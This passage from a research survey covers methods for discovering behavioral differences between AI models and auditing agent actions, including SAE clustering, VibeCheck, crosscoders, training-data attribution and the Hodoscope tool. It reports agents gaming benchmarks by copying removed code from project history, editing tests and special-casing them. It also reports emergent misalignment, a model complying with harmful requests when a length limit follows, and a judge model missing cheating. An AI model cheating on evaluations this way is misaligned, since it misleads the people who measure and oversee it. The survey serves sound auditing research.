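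The researchers clustered 1,000 solutions to school math problems using the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". Solutions in one cluster were organized by words like "first" and "then", those in another used connectors such as "so" and "since", and those in a third stated their calculations directly. An ordinary embedding grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time, and so did an embedding model instructed to group them by reasoning style.

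However, the method failed to group tweets by their known sentiments and emotions, and the researchers couldn't find a set of features that worked. They suggest that if an SAE has learned many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness rather than sadness from surprise. How fine the clusters are depends partly on how finely the SAE divides each subject.

SAE features work better than ordinary embeddings for finding some behaviors and worse for others. When the researchers searched for replies in which a model was stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned text about repetition, while SAE features returned text that repeated itself. But embeddings were much better at finding replies that asked the user a question, with an average precision of 0.50 against 0.16 for SAE features. An average precision of 1 means that every matching reply ranks above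 every non-matching reply.

### Features that predict an outcome

HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva, Peng and colleagues, trains its SAE on embeddings of the texts being studied, not on the activations of a language model reading them. It uses Lasso, a regression that penalizes the number and size of its weights, to select the features that best predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline, and names only those features.

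An inaccurate name can undo the work of the regression, since a feature might predict clicks even if its description does not. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on this loss. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(share without the description, share without the feature)

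Recall is how often the description fits when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the description fits. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of headlines, and 40% of those do well, against 20% of the others, so S(feature) is 0.20. If recall and precision are both 95%, δ is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and the description must separate the headlines by at least about 0.15. If both are 75%, δ is about 0.26, which is larger than S(feature), so the bound doesn't guarantee any separation.

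The method produced 60 hypotheses about headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews, and 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three baselines. Movva and colleagues think the method considers a wider range of hypotheses because it learns the features without reference to the outcome. Many of the findings they list are easy to guess, such as that Republicans talk more about illegal immigration, but some are less obvious, such as that headlines with questions addressed to the reader get fewer clicks. They report that on two of the datasets, the method found hypotheses that earlier detailed analyses had missed.

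The same method can compare two assistants if the outcome is which of them wrote a reply. If one tends to write longer replies, every feature common in long replies would help predict the writer, and these features could be selected instead of more interesting ones. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by letting the researcher name other variables that the feature selection should take into account.

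Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply SAEs to preference data, which record which of two replies people preferred. Developers train models on such data, so an unnoticed preference can become an unexpected behavior. The features capture how the two replies in a pair differ, for example in whether they use emojis. The researchers distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that people expressed. If the replies in a pair never differed in flattery, the choices between them could not show whether people like it. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reports that five to ten concepts, such as a reply having several paragraphs with headers, account for much of the preference signal across six datasets.

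The LLM judges that check hypotheses also have preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares methods for finding unknown preferences in these judges, and reports that SAE-based methods recovered substantially more interpretable features than the alternatives.

### Where one model predicts text better

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses an SAE to find contexts in which one model predicts the next word better than another. This task resembles the search for slices, and the correct answer is known because the text contains the next word. The SAE's input for each word is an embedding of 768 numbers plus the probabilities that the two models gave the word. Two numbers would have little influence among 770, so the researchers scale the probabilities up until they make up 70% of the input's magnitude.

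The researchers trained an SAE with 3,000 features on about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. For each feature, they grouped up to 50 words on which it was most active, and kept the group if the models' probabilities typically differed by more than 0.1 or by a factor of more than about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the groups and checked the names in a second pass. The researchers then corrected some names and discarded groups that made no sense.

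The method found differences much narrower than "writes better dialogue". One group consists of the word "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another of exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models were better at archaic spelling and vernacular. Models trained for chat were better on some features of conversation but worse overall, as measured by perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text). For Llama 2 7B, the chat version's perplexity was 13.9, against 9.9 for the base version. The method also found differences between models with nearly equal perplexity, which an average would have hidden.

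Tjuatja and Neubig evaluated the findings mainly by inspecting them. Their method measures how well models predict existing text, and a model that predicts emotional exclamation marks well won't necessarily use more of them when answering a question.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done poorly in several large tests. Peng and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and others with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations. In a study by Wu and others, four simpler methods detected 500 concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and further training were each better than the SAE at making a model mention a given concept. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in response to such results.

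Peng and colleagues argue that all these tasks start from a known concept. A person who wants to detect flattery can describe it to a judge or train a classifier on examples. SAEs are useful when the goal is to find an unknown concept, because they provide a list to search. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the SAE's reconstruction, which can't contain more information than the original activations and usually contains less.

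The argument is sound within its limits, because a feature can be a mediocre detector and still reveal a difference. Suppose 30% of the newer assistant's replies and 10% of the older one's open with a compliment, and a feature is active in 60% of replies that open this way and 5% of the rest. It will be active in 21.5% of the newer assistant's replies and 10.5% of the older one's. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 11, but the feature would still rank high on the list, and a judge can then measure how often each assistant actually opens with a compliment.

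But the negative results still matter. If a feature misses most cases of a rarer behavior, the difference may fall below the threshold, and nobody will know, because researchers don't have the right answers to check against as they do in a detection test.

For this purpose, SAEs should be compared with a proposer that reads samples of text rather than with simple classifiers, because such a proposer can also come up with unknown concepts. HypotheSAEs produced more significant findings than its baselines, but Movva and Peng developed that method themselves. Jiang and colleagues found that SAEs had an advantage in large comparisons and for hidden correlations, but little or none for simple differences between two sets.

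Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't say beforehand that it would answer the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's list of features, often called its dictionary, depends on the text it was trained on. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* points out that the hypotheses from a ready-made SAE were in effect generated earlier, when it was trained on other text. Jiang's team found that their SAE worked better for searching chats and similar text than for searching other text. They also repeated their test for planted correlations with a smaller SAE of about 16,000 features. It recovered none of the correlations, probably because it often lacked the relevant features. For instance, none of its feature labels contained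 "Croatian" or "Slavic".

Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that Goodfire may have removed a significant portion of the harmful ones. The missing 6% may include features for some of the behaviors that safety researchers most want to find.

The dictionary also depends on chance. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a paper on finding concepts more consistently, cites earlier work showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Running the same comparison with each of two SAEs would show which findings depend on which SAE is used.

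Finally, a language model still writes the labels. The features determine which texts are grouped together, so the model's biases have less influence than in a method where it proposes the categories. But most readers will see only the label, and a fixed label can be wrong for new material. In one case, personified objects appeared under "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena", so an analyst searching the labels for personification would have missed that feature.

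### Tracing a behavior to its training data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) cluster changes in activations without a dictionary and link the changes to training examples that may have caused them. They studied OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. In a training stage called direct preference optimization, OLMo 2 learned from 378,341 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better.

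For each of several hundred real prompts, they took a reply from the model before this stage and one from the model after it. They fed both to the earlier model and subtracted its average activations, which gives a direction for the change:

change = activations for the later reply − activations for the earlier reply

They did the same for a sample of training pairs, subtracting the activations for the rejected reply from those for the accepted one. If the two directions are similar, training on the pair pushes the model toward the observed change. They computed the similarity between every prompt and every training pair, then clustered the prompts and the pairs with Ward's method. Each cluster therefore contains prompts on which the model changed in similar ways and the training pairs that push it in that direction.

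One cluster consisted of replies with section titles in bold, and another of longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". In a third, the later model complied with harmful requests that the earlier one had refused. The matching training pairs marked a harmful reply as better than a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri found that the model often complied when a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, followed the request. On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave harmful replies 7.63% of the time, but almost never without the extra instruction. A standard test of harmful requests would probably have missed this behavior.

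To check whether the data caused the behavior, they ranked all the training pairs by similarity to it, changed the top 30,000 and trained the model again. The table shows the resulting rates of harmful replies, with the same changes to randomly chosen pairs as a control:

| Change to 30,000 pairs | Top-ranked pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 2.86% | 6.67% |
| Switch which reply counts as better | 1.66% | 4.96% |

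Switching random pairs also lowered the rate considerably, so the ranking accounts for only part of the drop from 7.63% to 1.66%. Switching pairs also reduced the model's score on a math test from 72.5% to about 68%, while removing them left it unchanged. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, choosing them by a language model's toxicity ratings of the replies worked better than using their own ranking (3.48% against 5.13%). Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with their method and $500 with the language model.

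Retraining is stronger evidence than a description of a cluster, because it tests whether the suspected cause affects the behavior. But people had to recognize the pattern in the cluster, and Xiao and Aranguri ran this test for only one behavior in one family of models. The test also requires the training pairs and a copy of the model from before it trained on them, which few developers publish.

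## Comparing successive versions of a model

The natural baseline for a new version of a model is the version it replaces. Xiao and Aranguri compared a model before and after one stage of training, but they needed its activations and training data. Someone who can only send prompts to both versions can still compare the replies, and using the same prompts for both rules out topic as the cause of a difference. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this kind of work to software review, in which programmers read the lines that changed instead of the whole program.

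### Axes that separate two models

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, call a recognizable trait of a model's replies a "vibe". They represent it as an axis with a low and a high end, such as formal to friendly. Their system looks for axes on which two models differ:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' replies, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes. The ones that come up most often go on to the next step.
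2. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B judge which reply in each pair is higher on each axis. Each judge reads every pair twice, with the replies in both orders, and its verdict counts as a tie if it depends on the order.
3. The program drops an axis if the judges hardly agree on it, or if it barely separates the models.
4. A simple statistical model uses the remaining axes to guess which model wrote which reply. GPT-4o reads the pairs it gets wrong, proposes new axes, and the loop starts again.

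The third step uses a separability score, which is an average over pairs of replies. Each pair counts as 1 if the first model's reply is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower and 0 for a tie. If the assistant's newer version opens 30% of its replies with a compliment and the older version opens 10% that way, the newer reply is higher in 27% of pairs and lower in 7%, so the score is 0.20. The program drops axes that score below 0.05, so it would discard a habit found in only 1% of replies, much as the SAE method's threshold does.

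A second statistical model uses the axes to predict which reply people preferred. The program doesn't drop axes that fail to predict preferences. Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4o for useful insights, so they assume that the axes matter to users. In the table below, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Comparison | Identified the model | Predicted the preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
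| Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on users' chats | 80% | 61% |
| The same, using ten axes that GPT-4o listed beforehand | 72% | 61% |
| Llama 405B with GPT-4o, on math problems | 97% | 73% |
| GPT-4V with Gemini 1.5 Flash, on image captions | 99% | 89% |

Language models, not people, supplied the preferences in the last two rows. On users' chats, the axes VibeCheck found were better than the ready-made list for telling the models apart but no better for predicting preferences. After one round, their accuracy at identifying the model was only 69%, lower than the ready-made list's, so the advantage came from the later rounds. One axis for math problems described Llama's tendency to divide its solution into labeled steps, which is easy to see and probably explains much of the 97%.

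Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with human readers. In an earlier study, 200 people had read answers by GPT-3.5 and by humans, and their observations yielded ten differences. VibeCheck found eight of these but missed that GPT sticks to the literal question and sometimes makes up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o failed to propose these two differences because they are weaknesses of GPT models. This is a reason to be careful when a developer uses one of its own models to look for faults in the next. VibeCheck can also return different axes each time it runs.

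### Testing a description by what it predicts

*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes one model at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads a model's answers on a subject in small batches and gradually builds a summary, or card, of the model's strengths and weaknesses. Cards based on a single reading of all the answers tended to be too general. A developer could write a card for each version of a model and compare the cards.

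To test the cards, Yang and colleagues gave another model two cards and two sets of answers to the same three questions, and asked it to match each card to a set. In high school physics it was right 73% of the time, compared with 59% when it received a few sample answers instead of the cards. But a rule that assumed the stronger model overall had done better on the three questions was right 70% of the time. Across seven academic subjects, matching with the cards was at most 3 percentage points more accurate than this rule.

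Sample answers worked better than cards (90% against 74%) for questions about whether a model would agree to become less helpful or honest. Yang and colleagues think one reason is that the models used characteristic phrases, which the cards are meant to leave out. The cards may therefore be useful for comparing skills, but they are a poor way to find such phrases.

*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) applied a similar test to small classifiers that make predictions from tables of data. It paired classifiers that were about equally accurate but disagreed in 15% to 30% of cases. One language model described how the two classifiers differed, and a second model used that description and one classifier's answers to predict the other classifier's answers. For decision trees that disagreed in 20% to 25% of cases, the second model was right up to 80% of the time, or 90% if the first model had also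 seen the structure of the trees.

The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because copying the first classifier's answers would be right 75% to 80% of the time. The cases where the classifiers disagree are more informative, since copying always fails there. In one test with another type of classifier, the predictions were right in 64% of these cases. Successive versions of an assistant will also give many similar replies, so a description of how they differ needs testing on the replies that aren't alike.

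### From pairs of replies to hypotheses

The method that Kempf and colleagues built in 2026 starts with 1,000 users' prompts from WildChat and one reply from each version. It then turns the pairs of replies into hypotheses:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, embeds the differences, and clusters them with HDBSCAN.
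3. Gemini summarizes each cluster in one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the differences in the cluster refer to.

Because of the placeholder, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. The program discards a cluster if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. This removes a lot of noise, but it can also remove real changes. For example, if a new version gives longer answers to programming questions and shorter ones to travel questions, the differences in length could split evenly between the two versions, and the program would discard the cluster.

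A judge checks the hypotheses against the same 1,000 prompts and rejects any hypothesis that the replies contradict. The judge then scores hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts.

### Frequency and accuracy

For each held-out prompt, the judge picks one of the two replies or "neither", and a pick is right if it is the version that the hypothesis is about. Kempf and colleagues use these verdicts to compute two scores:

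frequency f = (right + wrong) / all prompts

accuracy acc = right / (right + wrong)

Frequency shows how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy shows how reliably it points to the correct version when it does. Earlier work used a single score, the difference between how often the two models show the property. With these verdicts, the equivalent is

(right − wrong) / all prompts = f × (2 × acc − 1)

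Kempf and colleagues show with an example why this single score is misleading. Here it is as counts over 500 prompts:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 275 |
| Wrong | 0 | 225 |
| Neither | 450 | 0 |
| Frequency | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| f × (2 × acc − 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The first hypothesis applies to only one prompt in ten but always identifies the correct version, while the second applies to every prompt but is barely more reliable than chance. If the first were "recommends stopping a prescribed medicine", a developer might delay the release, whereas a slight tendency in every reply might not matter at all.

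VibeCheck's separability score has the same problem because it is the same calculation. For the compliments, f is 0.34 and acc is about 0.79, which gives 0.20 again.

Frequency measures how often the two versions differ in a property, which can be much less than how often the property occurs. The judge answers "neither" if the property is absent or if both replies show it equally. If both versions put a table in every reply, "offers a table" could therefore have a frequency of zero.

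Neither score measures whether a difference is worth knowing about, so Kempf and colleagues also average three language models' ratings of how interesting it is, from 1 to 5. Trivial or purely stylistic differences get low scores. A separate rating measures abstraction, from 1 for single words and punctuation to 5 for broad tendencies.

### Three tests

Kempf and colleagues compared their method with an adapted version of the SAE method by Jiang and others on three pairs of models. In the first two pairs, researchers had further trained the second model to show a known behavior. The table shows some of the hypotheses and their scores on the held-out prompts.

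| Changed model | Hypothesis about it | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| | Gives counterintuitive, potentially harmful advice, often as an overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 |
| | Gives much shorter replies | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
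| Gemma, trained to assume a female user | Gives much shorter replies | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% | 2.0 |
| | Repeats itself | Language model | 94.1% | 13.6% | 2.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, preview version | Uses tables to organize information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 |
| | Uses more table syntax, such as pipes and hyphens | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 |

**Harmful advice.** The first test used a small Qwen model. Training a model on one kind of harmful advice can make it harmful on other subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Both methods detected this effect. The language-model method's hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts, but it pointed to the changed model in all 17. Its combined score would have been 0.034, compared with 0.73 for the hypothesis about shorter replies. A developer who sorted the list by that score would find the most dangerous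 change ranked well below the change in length.

The interestingness ratings are harder to trust. The two hypotheses about harmful advice describe much the same fault, but the SAE version scored 4.33 and the plainer one 2.67. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the raters may have found the framing in terms of shortcuts and simplified solutions more interesting. If so, the rating depends partly on how the describer phrases a finding.

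The average reply fell from 496 tokens to 68 after the training, but only the language-model method reported this change. It was also the only method to report that the changed model made up facts.

In the second test, researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume that the user is a woman without saying so. Both methods missed this assumption but found real side effects of the training. The changed model's replies were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive.

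The training had worked, since the model assumed the user was female when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?" Kempf and colleagues therefore checked whether the WildChat prompts could reveal this assumption. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 as likely to do so. They sampled 200 replies to each of these 57 prompts from both versions and found that fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the versions. A larger check with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

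The judge was also inconsistent. Two replies about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one assumed a female user. Even if the behavior had been more common, such inconsistency could have made a difference between the versions harder to detect.

The third test compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Nobody had planted a behavior in either version, so this test is the closest of the three to what a developer or an outside tester would do. Both methods reported that the preview used more tables and headings. A count confirmed that the share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. The SAE method reported the mathematical notation explicitly, and the language-model method only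 indirectly.

According to Kempf and colleagues, these differences were previously undocumented. But the raters gave the finding about tables the lowest possible score for interestingness. The hypotheses were also less reliable than in the other tests, with an average accuracy of 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method, whereas both exceeded 87% on the specially trained models. Two ordinary versions of a commercial model seem to differ more subtly than a model does from a copy trained to misbehave, so success on planted behaviors may overstate how well these methods work on real releases.

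### Why two papers disagree about SAEs

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the two methods are comparable overall, but the language-model method produces more abstract hypotheses. Its average abstraction scores were between 3.8 and 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. This seems less favorable to SAEs than *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Jiang, Sun and colleagues reported larger differences at two to eight times lower cost. Dunlap (2026), in *So What's the Vibe?*, also presents SAE embeddings as a cheaper and more unified basis for the kinds of analysis that her earlier tools performed. Rivalry between research groups is an unlikely explanation, since Neel Nanda is an author of both SAE comparisons. The designs of the two studies differ in several ways that could matter:

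| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | One model with nine others, as well as pairs | Pairs only |
| Clusters in the language-model method | Exactly ten, from k-means | As many as HDBSCAN finds, less those without a clear direction |
| Hypotheses from the SAE method | At most 10 | 40 |
| What the SAE's reader model receives | The reply | The prompt and the reply |
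| What the judge does | Checks each reply for the property | Compares the two replies |
| Scores | Size of the difference, on the replies used to find it | Accuracy and frequency, on new prompts |

The choice of comparison probably matters most, since the advantage Jiang and colleagues found for SAEs was clearest with many models. Describing what distinguishes one reply from nine others is hard for a language model, whereas the SAE method only requires counting features. Comparing successive versions involves only two models, so the paper's results give little reason to expect a large advantage.

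The language-model method in the earlier paper was probably weaker as well. K-means assigned every difference to one of ten clusters, even odd remarks that HDBSCAN could have left out. The describer then wrote each cluster's label from the five differences closest to its center. If a cluster mixed remarks about tone, length and honesty, its label could easily be vague.

The scoring may also have favored the SAE. The SAE method selects the features whose frequencies differ most, and the earlier paper scored hypotheses by how much their frequencies differed. The language-model method looks for differences that come up repeatedly, which may not be the largest. Kempf and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their results can't show how much each change contributed. They also didn't measure cost, so the claim that SAEs are cheaper still stands.

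When a developer compares two versions of a model, an SAE can show that one version uses more pipes and hyphens, while a language model can describe that version as organizing information in tables. The language model's description is easier to understand, but the SAE's may be more useful for tracking down a formatting fault. Running both seems reasonable, since each found something the other missed.

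### What a comparison of replies leaves out

The Gemma test shows that detecting a change depends heavily on the prompt bank. Suppose a changed model assumed a female user in 30% of its replies to suitable prompts, and the original did so in 5%. With 57 suitable prompts out of 1,000, this would produce about 14 extra replies. A bank of 1,000 suitable prompts would produce 250, which any of these methods would almost certainly detect. Kempf and colleagues recommend choosing prompts to suit the behavior of interest, but a developer who does this for gender must already suspect that gender matters. Prompts from many different settings are better for finding unexpected changes, though no bank can cover everything. Single prompts also can't reveal a change that appears only late in a long conversation.

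A comparison with the previous version can also miss a habit that grows from release to release, as mentions of goblins did in OpenAI's models. If a habit rises from 1% of replies to 1.5% and then to 2%, each increase is only half a percentage point and may go unnoticed. Comparing the newest version with a much older one would show the whole increase, but would still miss a fault that every available version shares.

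Some changes might show up inside a model before they appear in its replies. Comparing the probabilities that two versions give to the next token is a step between examining their internals and comparing their replies. Kempf and colleagues looked for points in a reply where both versions were confident but disagreed strongly, then had both continue from there 20 times. This found real disagreements, but most were about formatting, such as whether to mark a heading with number signs or bold type.

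Jiralerspong and Bricken compare the activations themselves with a crosscoder, which extends a sparse autoencoder to two models. It learns one set of features for both, with a direction for each feature in each model. If a feature's direction has length a in the first model and b in the second, the ratio

a / (a + b)

is close to 1 for a feature that belongs mainly to the first model, and close to 0.5 for a shared one. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because those help reconstruct both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model alone.

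Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on models from different developers. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, the reserved features included several for pro-China narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening these features shifted the models' replies accordingly. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true differences, reserving features recovered more of them but usually also produced more false alarms, some of which were concepts that both models shared. The researchers accept the extra false alarms because they consider a missed difference worse in a safety audit.

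They suggest that comparing model internals could have caught the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update, but they didn't test this. They also report that Anthropic used such comparisons in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to track how behavior linked to recognizing evaluations emerged during training. Developers can compare the internals of their own models, but outsiders can do so only when the weights are public.

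Internal comparisons also depend on the texts given to the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats, a far broader sample than 1,000 prompts. But a feature that is never active on those texts can't appear in the results. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed Gemma's assumption about gender, though they didn't try it.

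## Comparing the actions of AI agents across groups

It is often most useful to compare AI agents by their individual actions, such as running a command or editing a file. An agent can break the rules in only one of dozens of steps, and a summary of the whole transcript might leave that step out. Hodoscope, a tool that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2026, therefore compares groups of agents action by action. It highlights what one group does more than the others, and a person then decides whether that is misbehavior.

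### How much the task matters

An agent's text is full of words from its task. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from a security company, studied four models that reviewed the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for security flaws. Clustering the embeddings of individual steps grouped them by what the code was about, such as database queries or web forms, rather than by what the agent was doing.

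The task also affects what agents do. Dar used fixed text patterns to sort the agents' steps into kinds of behavior, then compared how often each kind occurred in two runs, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same proportions. The similarity was 0.58 for two models working on the same warning and 0.29 for one model working on two different warnings. When comparing agents, giving them the same tasks therefore matters as much as giving chatbots the same prompts.

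### From actions to a map

Hodoscope first has a language model summarize each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did, such as "Read a range of lines from a source file", and one for why. The summary must leave out project-specific names and make clear whether the action failed. Zhong and colleagues refined the summary instructions on 19 hand-picked actions, none of which involved cheating.

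The program embeds the summaries and compresses the embeddings to a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. It then estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map. To do this, it places a small bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps within each group, so a group doesn't look denser just because it has more actions. With K groups, the density difference for group g at point p is

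Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [sum of f_h(p) over every other group h] / (K − 1)

where f_g is the density of group g. Suppose three models, A, B and C, work on the same tasks and have these densities at three places on the map:

| Place on the map | f_A | f_B | f_C | Δ_A | Δ_B | Δ_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading source code | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Running the tests | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
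| Looking up the answer | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

For model A in the last row, the calculation is 0.12 − (0.00 + 0.02)/2 = 0.11. Hodoscope colors positive differences red and negative ones blue, so looking up the answer stands out in A's map even though A spends far more of its time reading code. Model C sometimes looks up answers too, but the same area is blue in C's map because A does it much more often, so a reviewer who looked only at C's map could easily miss that C also cheats.

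The reviewer can click on points in the red areas or work through a suggested list. The list begins with the action that has the largest density difference. The program then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The weight rises with the density difference, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the first action on the list is a looked-up answer. Another looked-up answer, with a weight of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2 from the first, scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A different kind of action, with a weight of 0.5 and a distance of 2, scores 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, so it goes next. This ordering keeps the reviewer from reading the same behavior repeatedly.

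### One new flaw and two known ones

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on three sets of coding tasks, with more than 63,000 actions in total. The new finding came from Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite a software project after most of its code has been removed. When the researchers compared 15 models, a cluster of actions stood out in the map for MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was copying the removed code from the project's version history, which still contained it.

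OpenHands, which had run the agents, repaired the benchmark and tested models again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports that MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and that the model took nearly four times as long. Four other models each lost about 12.5 points, which Neubig takes as a sign that they had used the history to some degree.

The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is strong, because the reviewers saw the copying in its actions and both its score and its speed changed as expected. The evidence for the other four models is weaker. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks and that these four models each lost two. Agents can easily gain or lose that many when they are run again. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, also became faster after the repair, although writing the code should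 take longer than copying it.

The other two tests involved known problems. The second used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. They found separate clusters for different ways of cheating, such as changing the tests and adding special cases to satisfy them. In the third test, they compared the model iQuest-Coder-V1 with four others on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. An outdated setup had let iQuest look up later fixes in the project history, and these lookups formed a visible cluster although they made up only about 2% of its actions.

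### How soon a reviewer reaches a case

The researchers used fixed rules to identify clear cases of cheating and measured how far down the list the first one appeared. They repeated each test ten times, each time with a random half of the actions and a new map. The table gives the average position, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
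| Random sampling | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Hodoscope with weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without the other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |

The results for random sampling mostly reflect how common the cheating was. Clear cases made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0, so someone sampling at random would expect to find one after about six actions (1/0.173 ≈ 5.8). A reader who knew what to suspect would probably have found the flaw within a few dozen actions. Hodoscope saved much more reading on ImpossibleBench, where clear cases made up only 1.1% of actions.

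Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where Hodoscope without them did no better than random sampling, probably because the vocabulary of each task dominated the embeddings. The quality of the summarizer and embedding model mattered much less. The weaker summarizer, GPT-4o mini, and the weaker embedding model both dated from 2024, before GPT-5 and iQuest existed. A summarizer only has to describe an action clearly enough to separate it from others, even if it doesn't recognize the action as cheating.

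The row without the other groups weakens the case for Hodoscope's central idea, which is to compare groups. In this version, the program sampled where the target group's actions were densest and ignored the other groups. It did as well as the full version on Commit0 and almost as well on SWE-bench. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where results without the comparison varied widely between runs.

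The researchers used HDBSCAN to cluster the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. Although the researchers chose the minimum cluster size with knowledge of the right answers, the method still did worse than Hodoscope, and on SWE-bench it did worse than random sampling. Zhong and colleagues explain that the method can't distinguish an unusual action that occurs once from one that the agent repeats many times, whereas a density estimate is high only where actions concentrate.

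These positions understate the work of a real search. The researchers counted only the list for the group they knew contained the problem, while someone who didn't know which group to check would have had 15 lists to read for Commit0. They also counted a case as found as soon as it appeared on the list, whether or not a reader would have recognized it. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, the first 20 actions contained just over one clear case on average, so an inattentive reviewer could miss it.

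The researchers were the reviewers in all three case studies. They needed less than ten minutes for each discovery and opened at most 12 actions. They describe the two rediscoveries as blind, but two of the researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew how models cheat on it. Commit0 is the better test because nobody already knew about the flaw. A useful follow-up would measure how often outside reviewers find such problems and how much time they spend on harmless differences.

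Running the method is cheap. Processing 11,855 actions for the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35, most of it for the summaries.

### What a judge recognizes

A language model could read every action instead, but it may fail to identify which ones matter. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which iQuest looked up the later fix, and asked the model whether anything was suspicious. Claude labeled the action "a routine investigation step", but flagged it immediately after the researchers described the known exploit.

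This is a single example, and the judge's mistake is understandable. Programmers often look through a project's history, and doing so counts as cheating here only because the history contains the answer. A person who read the action by itself might also have let it pass. Hodoscope's map shows the reviewer that one model does this far more than others on the same tasks, which is a reason to look closer.

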